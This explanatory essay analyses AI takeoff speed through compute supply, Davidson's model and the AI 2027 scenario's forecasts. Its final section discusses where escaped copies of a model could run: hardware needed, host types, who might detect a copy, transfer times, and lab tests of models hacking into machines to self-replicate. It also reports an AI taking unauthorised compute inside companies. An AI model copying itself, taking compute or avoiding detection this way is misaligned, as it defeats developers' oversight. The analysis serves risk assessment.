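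The number of copies is also a poor measure of how much they achieve. A copy that writes 20 tokens a second and thinks for 72,000 tokens before it answers takes an hour to reply. devrandom points out that a group of weaker models might together reach human level before any single model does, though they would need more hardware. If it took 1,000 copies to match one good researcher, 290,000 copies would match 290, which would be a useful addition to an AI company's staff but far from enough to take over research.

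Running that many copies would also compete with training for chips. The page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that finishing a training run frees its hardware to run large numbers of copies. This is true, but the developer would normally use that hardware to start on the next model. It can run the full number of copies only if it stops training or finds other chips for one of the two jobs.

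### The dispute over building more chips

Hadshar and Lintz argue in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* that the overhang is plausibly smaller now than it will be later, which favours a more gradual takeoff if powerful AI comes soon. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can.) They say that a technical advance in computing or a sudden rise in investment could enlarge the overhang. A moratorium on large training runs could also enlarge it, since chip-making might continue while developers could not use the chips for bigger models.

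The size of that last effect depends on chip production. If regulators capped training runs for ten years while the world's computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the world would end up with about 14,000 times as much computing power. Anyone who broke the cap could then train a far more powerful model than any before. But a cap would also remove one of the main reasons to buy chips, so the stock would probably grow much more slowly.

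OpenAI similarly wrote in 2023 that reaching AGI sooner seemed more likely to lead to a slow takeoff because there would be less of a compute overhang. In early 2024, news reports said that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to raise as much as $7 trillion for chip factories. Critics said this plan contradicted OpenAI's argument, because it would add to the stock of chips that a new AI could use.

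Defenders of the plan replied that the effect depends on whether the chips sit idle or do other work. If AI companies install new chips as soon as factories make them, models improve step by step, and people can find safety problems while the hardware is still too limited for the most dangerous systems. One defender contrasted this with a world where people ignore AI for 20 years while the price of computing halves every two and a half years. Computing that costs $7 trillion at the start would cost $27 billion by the end, and someone would eventually buy it all at once.

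The critics answered that the right comparison was between OpenAI with the chip plan and OpenAI without it, since nobody was proposing to ignore AI. They also doubted that suiting only one kind of model would make specialised chips safe. A new factory can switch to other designs, and if it takes over the market for AI chips, older factories will make more of everything else.

One defender eventually accepted that the plan would speed up the takeoff, but not so much that people would have no time to respond. In his example, running one human-level AI takes $500,000 of chips. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on chips and 90% went to AI, this would add the equivalent of 1.8 million workers a year. That is small compared with the world's workforce but enormous as a number of AI researchers, and the takeoff depends mainly on research.

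In a thought experiment from the same debate, everyone on Earth sleeps for 20 years and then carries on where they left off. The takeoff comes 20 years later and is exactly as fast. A delay changes the speed only if it holds back one input more than another. Delaying only software enlarges the overhang, while delaying only chips shrinks it. *Foom and doom 1* adds that a smooth takeoff needs some bottleneck that is slow to remove. The critics feared that chips were the main bottleneck and that Altman wanted to remove it.

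Bostrom thought more hardware would make AI arrive sooner and make the takeoff faster. *Superintelligence 27*, another guide in the same series, lists his reasons. With more computing power, developers need less understanding to build an intelligent machine, and they have more hardware left over afterward. He also expected abundant hardware to help small projects, which might care less about safety.

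### The date and the speed

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy gives a way to calculate both. Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. Bostrom's takeoff starts later, at human-level AI, and ends at superintelligence. Davidson expects that later period to last less than a year, mainly because human-level AI would speed up software research more than tenfold.

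His calculation resembles a journey, with a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI for all cognitive tasks than for 20% of them. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten, with anything from one to eight factors plausible. The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run:

growth in effective compute = growth in software quality + growth in computing per dollar + growth in spending on the run

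He estimates that without any help from AI, effective compute would at first grow by 0.7 factors of ten a year, or fivefold. Part of this growth comes from using a larger share of the world's AI chips for one run. Once that share can't rise any further, growth would fall to 0.4 factors of ten a year, or 2.5-fold. At an average of 0.5 factors of ten a year, effective compute would take eight years to grow by four factors of ten.

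In the simple version, suppose the world had twice as many chips throughout and the largest run used the same share of them. Doubling adds 0.3 factors of ten, so at 0.5 a year, AI would reach both the 20% and the 100% mark about seven months earlier. The takeoff would come sooner but still last eight years. If the extra chips arrived after AI had passed the 20% mark, only the 100% mark would come earlier, and the takeoff would be about seven months shorter.

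A larger stock of chips therefore makes the takeoff start sooner, while faster growth during the takeoff makes it shorter. Chips built earlier but not yet used for the largest run count as growth when the developer starts using them. Critics and defenders of Altman's plan could both be right, depending on when the chips arrive and how quickly developers start using them.

Davidson's full model adds delays and other obstacles to human investment, which lengthen the takeoff to 12 years. It then lets AI do a growing part of the research, which shortens the takeoff to five years. When he varies the uncertain inputs at random, the median takeoff is about three years. The table shows these results next to his own estimates, which allow for some things the model leaves out.

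| Chance that takeoff takes no longer than this | Model, all cognitive tasks | Davidson's own estimate, all cognitive tasks | Davidson's own estimate, AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years | 25 years |

The takeoff lasts longer for research tasks because he expects AI to be able to automate 20% of them earlier. By the time AI can automate 20% of the wider economy's tasks, it may already be doing much of the research.

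The model's median date for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than in the Bio Anchors report that Davidson built on, although both make the same assumptions about how much compute training would take. One reason for the earlier date is that developers could use an enormous number of AI copies to automate the remaining work sooner. The forecasts are hard to check as events unfold because, as Davidson says, measuring what share of tasks AI can do is difficult. The model also leaves out shortages of training data and the time it takes to put AI to use.

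Unlike Shulman and Sandberg, Davidson finds in his model that early takeoffs tend to be fast. His median guess is that AGI would need 10³⁶ operations to train with the methods of 2020. If the median were 10³¹, he would raise the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year from about 25% to 40%. When AI is easier to build, the distance is probably shorter, and the largest training run still uses only a small part of the world's chips, so developers can quickly raise that share. Shulman and Sandberg expected the first developers to be near the limit of what they could afford, so the disagreement is partly about how close developers are to that limit when the takeoff begins.

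On present figures, there seems to be room for larger training runs, but not enough to cover Davidson's best guess for the distance, which is four factors of ten. At 30% of peak speed, the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could do about 74 times as many operations in 90 days as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4's training run. That is 1.9 factors of ten, and it assumes that one developer had every chip in the world. A developer with a quarter of them would have 1.3. The largest runs have probably grown since Grok 4, which would leave less room.

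### Buying chips at the decisive moment

A developer with an impressive new AI could probably raise a lot of money very quickly. Greenblatt and Mallen list this as one way a company could build AI capable of taking over the world without first using AI to expand chip production more than tenfold above the existing trend. The developer could buy chips from existing production, including factories that now make chips for phones and other products.

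They give a 75% chance that such AI will be feasible without a massive expansion, if AIs that outperform the top human experts arrive before 2040, and about a 60% chance that it will actually happen that way. These figures also cover other routes, such as fast software progress. A commenter thought them too high, because AI has so far advanced through more hardware, better algorithms and more spending together, and saw no reason for algorithms to start improving faster than the other two at that stage.

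When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI chips took up about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. Converting all of that production to AI chips would have raised their output about 6.7-fold. If the world's computing power would otherwise grow 2.6-fold in a year, a full conversion on the first day would make it grow almost 12-fold, to about 4.5 times what it would have been by the end of the year.

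That is a very favourable assumption. Factories need time to switch production, other customers have contracts, and more circuits would not relieve the shortage of memory and packaging. AI's share of TSMC's output has probably risen as well, which leaves less to convert. Renting chips that are already running would be much faster, though the developer would have to outbid their current users.

Greenblatt also roughly estimates how much extra chips would speed up research. From guesses and a small poll, he concludes that AI researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute. This suggests that the pace of research is proportional to compute^0.4 × labour^0.6. He assumes that adding researchers helps less than making them faster, so ten times as many researchers provide only about five times (10^0.7) as much effective labour.

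If people do the research, more chips help only with experiments. If AI copies do it, more chips also provide more researchers:

| Chips available for research | Pace with the same human researchers | Pace if AI researchers increase with the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 6.6 times |
| 100 times | 6.3 times | 44 times |

So the same chip purchase matters much more once AI can do the research. But the formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, which rules out the strict ceilings that some economists expect when compute is fixed. Any chips the developer bought during a software explosion would also add to the pace in Forethought's simulations.

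### Little idle hardware

The rise in rental prices in early 2026 suggests that few AI chips are idle. A developer with a much better AI would therefore get most of its extra computing power from chips already in use for other work.

An AI company could move its own chips to research faster than it could get more from elsewhere. If OpenAI had stopped serving users in 2025, its research compute would have roughly doubled. By the formula above, that would have made research only 1.3 times as fast with human researchers, or 1.8 times as fast with AI ones. OpenAI would also have lost most of its income. To get more chips, it would have had to compete with Google, Meta and other buyers.

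More efficient software would allow more copies of a model to run on the same chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a cluster that could run 100,000 copies of a model could then run 300,000 copies of an equally capable one, although part of that gain may depend on large-scale experiments. An AI that found such improvements faster could add copies without a chip purchase that suppliers or competitors would notice.

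High demand for chips could also end before powerful AI arrives. If investors lost confidence and AI companies cut back, the chips they had already bought would still work, and rental prices would fall. If a software breakthrough came a few years later, before those chips wore out, a large amount of cheap hardware would already be available, much as Shulman and Sandberg described.

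## How does the AI 2027 scenario turn chips into copies and speed?

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own AI research. By March 2027, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding part of AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. In the ending where nobody slows down, it has a superintelligence by December. Clippy had to rent or steal most of its hardware, while OpenBrain's AIs improve on chips the company already pays for. (A separate scenario, the Rogue Replication Timeline, follows copies that escape and is discussed below.)

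The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for these events, but their median estimates were later. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggests treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

*Compute Forecast* (2025), by the scenario's co-author Romeo Dean, gives the calculations behind the story. Dean starts with the world's chips, estimates the leading company's share, divides that share among uses and works out how many AI researchers it could run. He considers the first two steps fairly well informed and calls the division among uses a best guess.

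### From the world's chips to one company's

Dean expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. This growth would come from chips doing 1.35 times as much work per unit of area each year and factories making 1.65 times as much chip area. Production depends on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Dean expects capacity for both to double each year, but uses the lower figure of 1.65 because newer designs are harder to make. He thinks the supply of the circuits themselves will become a constraint only after 2027, when growth in chip production could fall to about 1.25-fold a year.

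The leading company's share of the stock rises from about 5% to 20%. Because the stock also grows, the company goes from 500,000 H100-equivalents to about 20 million, a 40-fold increase in less than three years.

In the scenario, the world has an average of 38 million H100-equivalents while OpenBrain trains its model Agent-2, from April 2026 to March 2027. OpenBrain has 14% of them and uses 36% of its share for training, or 1.9 million. At 30% of peak 16-bit speed, these would do about 1.8 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, close to the 2 × 10²⁸ in the forecast and about a thousand times the estimate for GPT-4.

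### What the company does with its chips

| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Producing synthetic training data | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AIs | 2% | 3% | 4% |
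| Average total, in H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 7 million | 15 million |

The compute for experiments grows about 500-fold over these three years, from 10,000 H100-equivalents to more than 5 million. The share for running AI researchers stays at 6% throughout 2027. Dean expects research labour to be plentiful and experiments scarce, so extra copies would use up chips that the existing copies need for experiments.

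Greenblatt's formula, compute^0.4 × labour^0.6, supports this choice for early 2027. With his discount for adding researchers, research would go only about 7% faster if OpenBrain doubled its copies by moving 6% of its compute from experiments.

The starting point is doubtful, however. Dean assigns 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 to training runs and 4% to experiments. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that final training runs took only about 7% of the company's compute spending that year. Part of the difference arises because Dean also counts training for models that OpenAI had not released. But if experiments already took much more than 4%, moving chips from other uses could not increase the compute for experiments nearly as much as the table shows.

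### How many copies, and how fast

Dean estimates the size of OpenBrain's model from GPT-4o, which he assumes uses 200 billion parameters per token. He multiplies this by the square root of 1,000 because the new model is trained with about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. The result is 6.3 trillion parameters, which he rounds up to 10 trillion.

He also assumes that OpenBrain has a new chip built for running models, with the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s, the memory speed of 200, and 17.8 terabytes of memory. In early 2027, 6% of OpenBrain's compute equals about 4,000 of these chips.

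At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 5 terabytes. Each copy needs another 25 gigabytes for its key-value cache, assuming it works with 20,000 tokens of text. After setting aside some memory for other purposes, a chip has 11 terabytes left, enough for 440 copies. For each token, the chip reads the weights once and all 440 caches, 16 terabytes in total. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second:

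tokens per second = memory speed / (weights + caches)

OpenBrain can make copies run faster by spreading the model over several chips, which read different parts of it at the same time. In Dean's other example, the model is spread over ten chips that run only ten copies, each writing about 1,350 tokens a second. The table applies his method to all 4,000 chips. The second row reproduces his published estimate for early 2027, and the third is close to the figures in the story.

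| Chips sharing one model | Copies per model | Total copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 1.76 million | 45 | 79 million |
| 4 | 300 | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| 9 | 450 | 200,000 | 400 | 80 million |
| 10 | 10 | 4,000 | 1,350 | 5 million |

OpenBrain gives up more than 90% of its total output to run the fastest copies. The tradeoff looks much better in the middle rows, but those figures rely on Dean's assumption that the links between chips never slow the work.

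The calculation also covers only memory. By the usual approximation, 200,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model writing 400 tokens a second each need a total of 1.6 × 10²¹ operations a second. That is slightly more than the combined peak 4-bit speed of the 4,000 chips, and real systems run well below their peak. A mixture-of-experts model could reduce the arithmetic to about a quarter, but its full set of weights would be larger and take longer to read.

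NVIDIA's B200 has 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic speed but only 2.2 times its memory speed. If OpenBrain had to use B200s instead of the new chip for the same 6% of its compute, it would have less than half the memory speed that Dean assumes, and would have to run fewer copies or slower ones.

### The workforce of March 2027

In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a new model, Agent-3, at 30 times human thinking speed. AI 2027 puts human thought at about 10 words a second, so each copy produces 300 words, or roughly 400 tokens, a second. Dean's table for the same quarter has 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, about 17 times human speed. Both use roughly the same hardware, but Dean's table has more copies running at a lower speed.

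AI 2027 equates these copies to 50,000 of the best human coders working 30 times as fast. It also says in a footnote that each of these coders uses about eight copies of Agent-3, which would give 25,000 coders instead. Even 25,000 coders at that speed would do as much coding as 750,000 top programmers, and 50,000 would do as much as 1.5 million.

All this labour makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. Since AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute, overall progress is only roughly twice as fast.

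### Why 100 times faster coding gives a fivefold speed-up

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains why the overall speed-up is small. It assumes that a superhuman coder makes the coding part of research about 100 times faster. Researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next. If coding took half of a project's time and nothing else changed, the project would go less than twice as fast. For a fivefold speed-up, coding would have to take about 81% of the time.

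Kokotajlo and Lifland reach about fivefold by estimating how cheap coding would help a company get more from its experiments:

| Change | Estimated effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Giving most of the chips to the most promising project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Finding bugs early and stopping experiments sooner | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
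| Blind spots that all copies share | 0.8 to 1 times |

The first change works because teams no longer have to wait for code before using their chips. In a company today, giving one team all the chips instead of a fifth of them might make it only 1.5 times as fast, since it would still spend much of its time programming. With instant programming, it could work nearly five times as fast.

Combined, these guesses give 5.8, with a range from 3.4 to 10. AI 2027 adopts 5 as its estimate, and the story starts at 4 in March. The figure is low mainly because the supply of experiments is fixed and because more coding adds less once coding is no longer the bottleneck.

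### From fourfold to fiftyfold

By June, OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would without AI. By September they improve 50 times as fast, and 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at 50 times human speed. That is 1.5 times as many copies as in March, each thinking 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, these increases would make research only about 1.6 times as fast as in March, but the story's multiplier rises 12.5-fold. Nearly all of the remaining gain, almost eightfold, has to come from better research judgement, which AI 2027 calls "research taste".

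The *Takeoff Forecast* makes a separate estimate for an AI that can do all of a top researcher's work. It starts by supposing that every human researcher became 30 times faster. With the same compute, each could then run only a thirtieth as many experiments per hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland, like Greenblatt, guess from small polls that progress would be 40% as fast with a tenth of the compute, which they extend to 22% with a thirtieth. Multiplying 30 by 22% gives overall progress about 7 times as fast.

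Having 30 times as many researchers then multiplies the speed of research by 3, and making them all as good as the company's best multiplies it by another 2.5. A penalty for the researchers' similarity to one another lowers the result to 26. AI 2027 uses 25 as its estimate of how many times faster research would go with 900 times as much labour of that quality.

The polls provide weak support. The median estimate from six AI safety researchers was that progress would run at 60% of its usual pace with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because work at leading companies needs more compute. If they had kept 60% and extended it in the same way, the first step would have given about 14 instead of 7, and the final result would have doubled. Another method, which multiplied individual improvements, gave 417, but they set that figure aside because it felt too high.

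The rest of the takeoff depends on similar judgements. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need for each advance, then divide by the speed-up from AI:

| Advance | Median time for human researchers alone | Speed-up from AI, from start to end of the step | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (15% chance of no delay) | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
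| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

These estimates assume no growth in training compute, so the takeoff comes entirely from software. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the story. The 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025, the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

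### Can better judgement replace experiments?

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a careful version of the objection that experiments need compute. In this version, smarter researchers might use the same chips more efficiently, but that would start an intelligence explosion only after AI was already smarter than human researchers.

He accepts that the objection is partly right, but argues that AI could help earlier in many small ways. For example, even if adding researchers no longer helped, making the same researchers think faster should help somewhat. He also cites the surveys, in which most researchers expected AI assistants to bring some speed-up even if compute stayed the same. He expects these small gains to build on each other and produce superintelligence in about a year.

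The reply is convincing for modest speed-ups. The March figure of 4 fits even under the ceiling of 5.7 implied by the manufacturing estimates, but the June and September figures exceed it. Those figures require research taste to keep improving far beyond the human range and to keep producing large gains from a limited number of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that taste alone could eventually make at least a thousandfold difference. They rely mainly on a small survey comparing the best researchers with average ones, which provides little evidence about taste better than the best human's.

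A reader of Dean's forecast raised a narrower objection about timing. Companies build large training sites around one generation of chips, so compute grows in steps, and OpenBrain would have less than the forecast's smooth curve shows while it waited for the next generation. The reader still thought runs of about 10²⁸ operations were possible in late 2026. Dean agreed, and said he had written the forecast before NVIDIA announced some of its plans. He also said that by 2027 the story includes urgent demand for experiment compute and specialised chips, which would change what companies build. Growth in steps would move some dates by months without affecting the main argument.

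### The chips have arrived roughly on schedule

| Quantity | AI 2027 forecast | Later evidence | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, mid-2026 | about 27 million H100-equivalents, between the year-end figures | about 31 million sold | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company, end of 2025 | about 1.6 million, or 9% of the world's stock | 1.74 million at OpenAI, or 9% of all sold | On pace |
| Largest training run, early 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ in the largest run with a public estimate | Behind or undisclosed |
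| Leading company's power capacity, end of 2027 | 10 gigawatts | OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number during 2027 | On pace if the sites open |
| Share of compute for running AI researchers, 2026 | 4% | No public figures | Unobservable |

Epoch AI estimates that the world's compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, faster than Dean's 2.25-fold. If OpenAI's compute keeps growing fourfold a year and the world's 2.6-fold for two more years, OpenAI's share will reach about 21% at the end of 2027, almost exactly the forecast.

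Spending is further ahead of the forecast. Dean expected the world to spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026. Five American companies invested $230 billion in the third quarter, a yearly rate of $920 billion, although some of that went to things other than AI data centres.

The gap in training runs is the hardest to interpret. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations would have taken about 90 days on all the hardware OpenAI had at the end of 2025, or about seven months on the 40% that Dean assigns to training. The chips were therefore available, whether or not any company used them for such a run.

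Power is also close to the forecast, though Dean underestimated how much each chip would need in 2025. He assumed 0.75 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, but OpenAI had about 1.1. If OpenAI's figure keeps falling by 30% a year, 20 million H100-equivalents would need about 11 gigawatts at the end of 2027.

### The speed-up has not

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, reached a similar view of the hardware in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found compute growth mostly on pace, except perhaps in the largest training run. Its best guess, which it called extremely uncertain, was that no leading company had trained a model with much more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

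Giving each category equal weight, it estimated that overall progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the story. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, because seven of them concern compute, which scored high.

AI's contribution to research fell behind the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI nearly doubles the speed of algorithmic progress by the end of 2026. When AI Futures Project graded the predictions in February, Anthropic's technical staff had reported a median twofold gain in coding, which implies a much smaller gain in research as a whole. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer to complete tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools.

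An outside reviewer at Second Thoughts questioned this prediction's especially low grade of 17%. One of the graders replied that the low grade mostly came from a lower estimate of how much AI was already helping at the start, rather than from slow growth since then. The grader also said AI companies' revenue, which pays for the chips, had moved further ahead of the forecast.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, its 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. AI Futures Project also expects growth in training compute and the number of human researchers to slow, which moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

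The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it expected AI to help less before that point. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was in the early 2030s, with a takeoff of about two years. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

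## Where could copies of a powerful model run?

In AI 2027, every copy of Agent-3 runs on OpenBrain's own chips, but a copy outside its developer's control needs someone else's hardware. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent putting its weights, application code and the software that runs them onto other machines without human supervision. The code takes up little space, but the weights of a powerful model are very large, so memory is the first limit on where it can run.

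### The memory one copy needs

Mistral Large 4, a model from October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights take up 1.05 terabytes, which requires 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Such chips usually come in servers of eight, so in practice a copy needs two servers, or 16 chips. These have 1.28 terabytes in total, which leaves 230 gigabytes for the key-value cache. The H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a single server with eight of those has just enough memory to hold the weights.

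If each copy needs 16 H100-equivalents, the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 could run at most about 1.25 million copies. At most 16 million of them were running, which lowers the limit to a million. Reaching even that limit would require diverting every AI chip in the world from its current use. These figures are rough because H100-equivalents measure speed, not memory.

This ceiling applies to copies that each have their own set of weights. Copies on the same servers can share one set, and then the cache limits their number. If each copy needed 25 gigabytes of cache, as Dean assumes for a much larger model, nine would fit on the two servers, and the world's chips could run about 11 million. But switching off those two servers would stop all nine.

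The difference matters for an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, who thought a server would need only about one ten-millionth of the world's AI chips to run a copy of Agent-2, OpenBrain's model before Agent-3. He reasoned that OpenBrain had about 15% of the world's AI compute and could run roughly a million copies on it. Those figures give one part in 6.7 million, or six or seven of the 44 million H100-equivalents that Dean's forecast implies for the start of 2027.

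However, this average assumes that copies share weights. If Agent-2 has the 10 trillion parameters that Dean assumes, its weights take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter and need 63 H100s. The first copy at any site therefore needs about nine times as much hardware as the average copy. Kokotajlo expected many servers to qualify, probably including some academic clusters and hobby projects. Academic clusters are still plausible, but 63 H100s at $30,000 each cost about $1.9 million, which rules out most hobbyists.

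### Compressed and smaller models

Storing Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits per weight instead of 8 shrinks it to 525 gigabytes, so it fits on one eight-chip server. Twenty million chips could then run at most 2.5 million copies, twice as many as at 8 bits. The model loses some accuracy because each weight is rounded more coarsely. The loss is often small at 4 bits but usually grows quickly below that.

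A smaller model can run on many more machines. The Qwen models in the table are openly available and come from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Smallest host at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2, on Dean's assumption | 10 trillion | 10 terabytes | 5 terabytes | 63 H100s |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 1.05 terabytes | 525 gigabytes | 7 H100s |
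| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 122 gigabytes | 61 gigabytes | 1 H100 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 gigabytes | 13.5 gigabytes | 1 gaming graphics card with 16 gigabytes |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 9 gigabytes | 4.5 gigabytes | 1 home computer with 8 gigabytes |

Smaller models are usually less capable than larger ones of the same generation, but newer small models can outperform older large ones. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether models could copy themselves to another machine. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 succeeded in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse, compared with 19% for the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. At 35 billion parameters, the success rate rose from zero in the older version to 13% in the newer one. So each year more machines can run a model with a given skill, even if nobody builds new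 ones. However, these tests covered breaking in and copying, and a model that is good at both may still be poor at AI research.

A model can also run on machines too small to hold it if each one takes part of the weights. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 15 Android TV boxes, with 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory each, ran a 26-billion-parameter model from Google. The boxes cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an article in an investment newsletter.

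That is about 1,400 tokens an hour. The example based on Vinge's Mailman, who needed hours of processing for seconds of thought, came to about 115. A copy on TV boxes would be faster than that, but it would still take 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens. (The next section looks at how well scattered machines can work together.)

### Kinds of host

| Host | Capacity | Number | Who might notice a copy |
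|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer's own clusters | Up to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | A handful of companies | The developer, which controls the machines and their records |
| Commercial clouds | A large share of the world's AI chips | Many providers, though a few own most of the chips | The provider, which sees the payments and the workload |
| Company and university servers | From one server to thousands of chips | Unknown, but probably many thousands | Network staff, and users who are waiting for chips |
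| Home computers with graphics cards | Usually 8 to 32 gigabytes of graphics memory | Many millions | The owner, from noise, heat and slow programs |
| TV boxes and other gadgets | 1 to 4 gigabytes in Zhou and Freeman's boxes | Many millions | The owner, though many would not |

A developer's own clusters are the easiest place for a copy to run, because the weights are already there. A copy of Mistral Large 4 would need 16 chips, less than one part in 100,000 of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Robert Wiblin, discussing a 2026 report by METR on unauthorised AI deployments inside AI companies, suggests that a model might take extra compute simply because training rewards it for solving problems by any available means. But the developer can inspect every machine and switch it off, so a copy could stay hidden there only if the developer didn't look carefully.

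A cloud provider also controls its machines and expects payment. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, 16 chips cost between $210,000 and $420,000 a year. A copy with no backer would have to earn that much to keep running there. If nine copies shared the servers, each would have to earn $23,000 to $47,000. A 27-billion-parameter model on a single chip would need to earn $13,000 to $26,000 a year.

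Early attempts to make AI agents support themselves suggest that earning enough to do so is hard. Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*, a Swedish news report from October 2026, describes iLands, a platform where AI agents have to pay for the computing they use. The company says it had more than 89,000 agents in early October. In September, 173 were dormant because they had run out of money. An agent called Wren, which had offered a local newspaper an article for $75, recorded on 29 September that it could afford five more days and had not earned anything. Another had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20. These agents use the platform with the company's permission, and more capable models may do better, but these cases give little reason to think that an agent can easily pay for two servers.

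An AI could run on company and university servers without paying for them, but their owners bought them for other work. The size of the weights could also reveal a copy. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly argues that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be very conspicuous. Sending the 1.05 terabytes of Mistral Large 4 over a connection of one gigabit a second would take 2.3 hours. His objection is weaker for a 9-billion-parameter model, which at 4 bits per parameter would take 36 seconds to send over the same connection.

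Household devices are numerous but weak. Zhou and Freeman estimated what an AI could do with a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that researchers documented in early 2026. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report on the study, such a fleet could run about 133,000 copies of a model, with combined computing power of at most about 40 H100s, the number in five ordinary AI servers.

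The useful output would probably be lower still. If each copy produced 0.39 tokens a second, as the 15 TV boxes did, 133,000 copies would produce about 52,000 a second. A few H100s could match that, because this model uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token. Copies on household devices could therefore be very hard to remove but contribute almost nothing to research. Even if 40 H100s' worth of scattered hardware worked perfectly together, it would need more than two years to train the 70-billion-parameter example model.

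### Copying in the laboratory

Tests in 2026 showed that models can carry out every step of copying themselves under easy conditions. Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. They told each model to get into a second machine, install a complete working copy there and check that the copy answered requests. The second machine had one simple security weakness, no other defences and access to suitable chips.

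The success rates leave out attempts in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 times out of 124. Counting refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%, and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 33% to 27%. But refusals may not stop someone who wants to release such an agent, because anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to refuse less. The higher figures are therefore probably a better guide to what the models can do.

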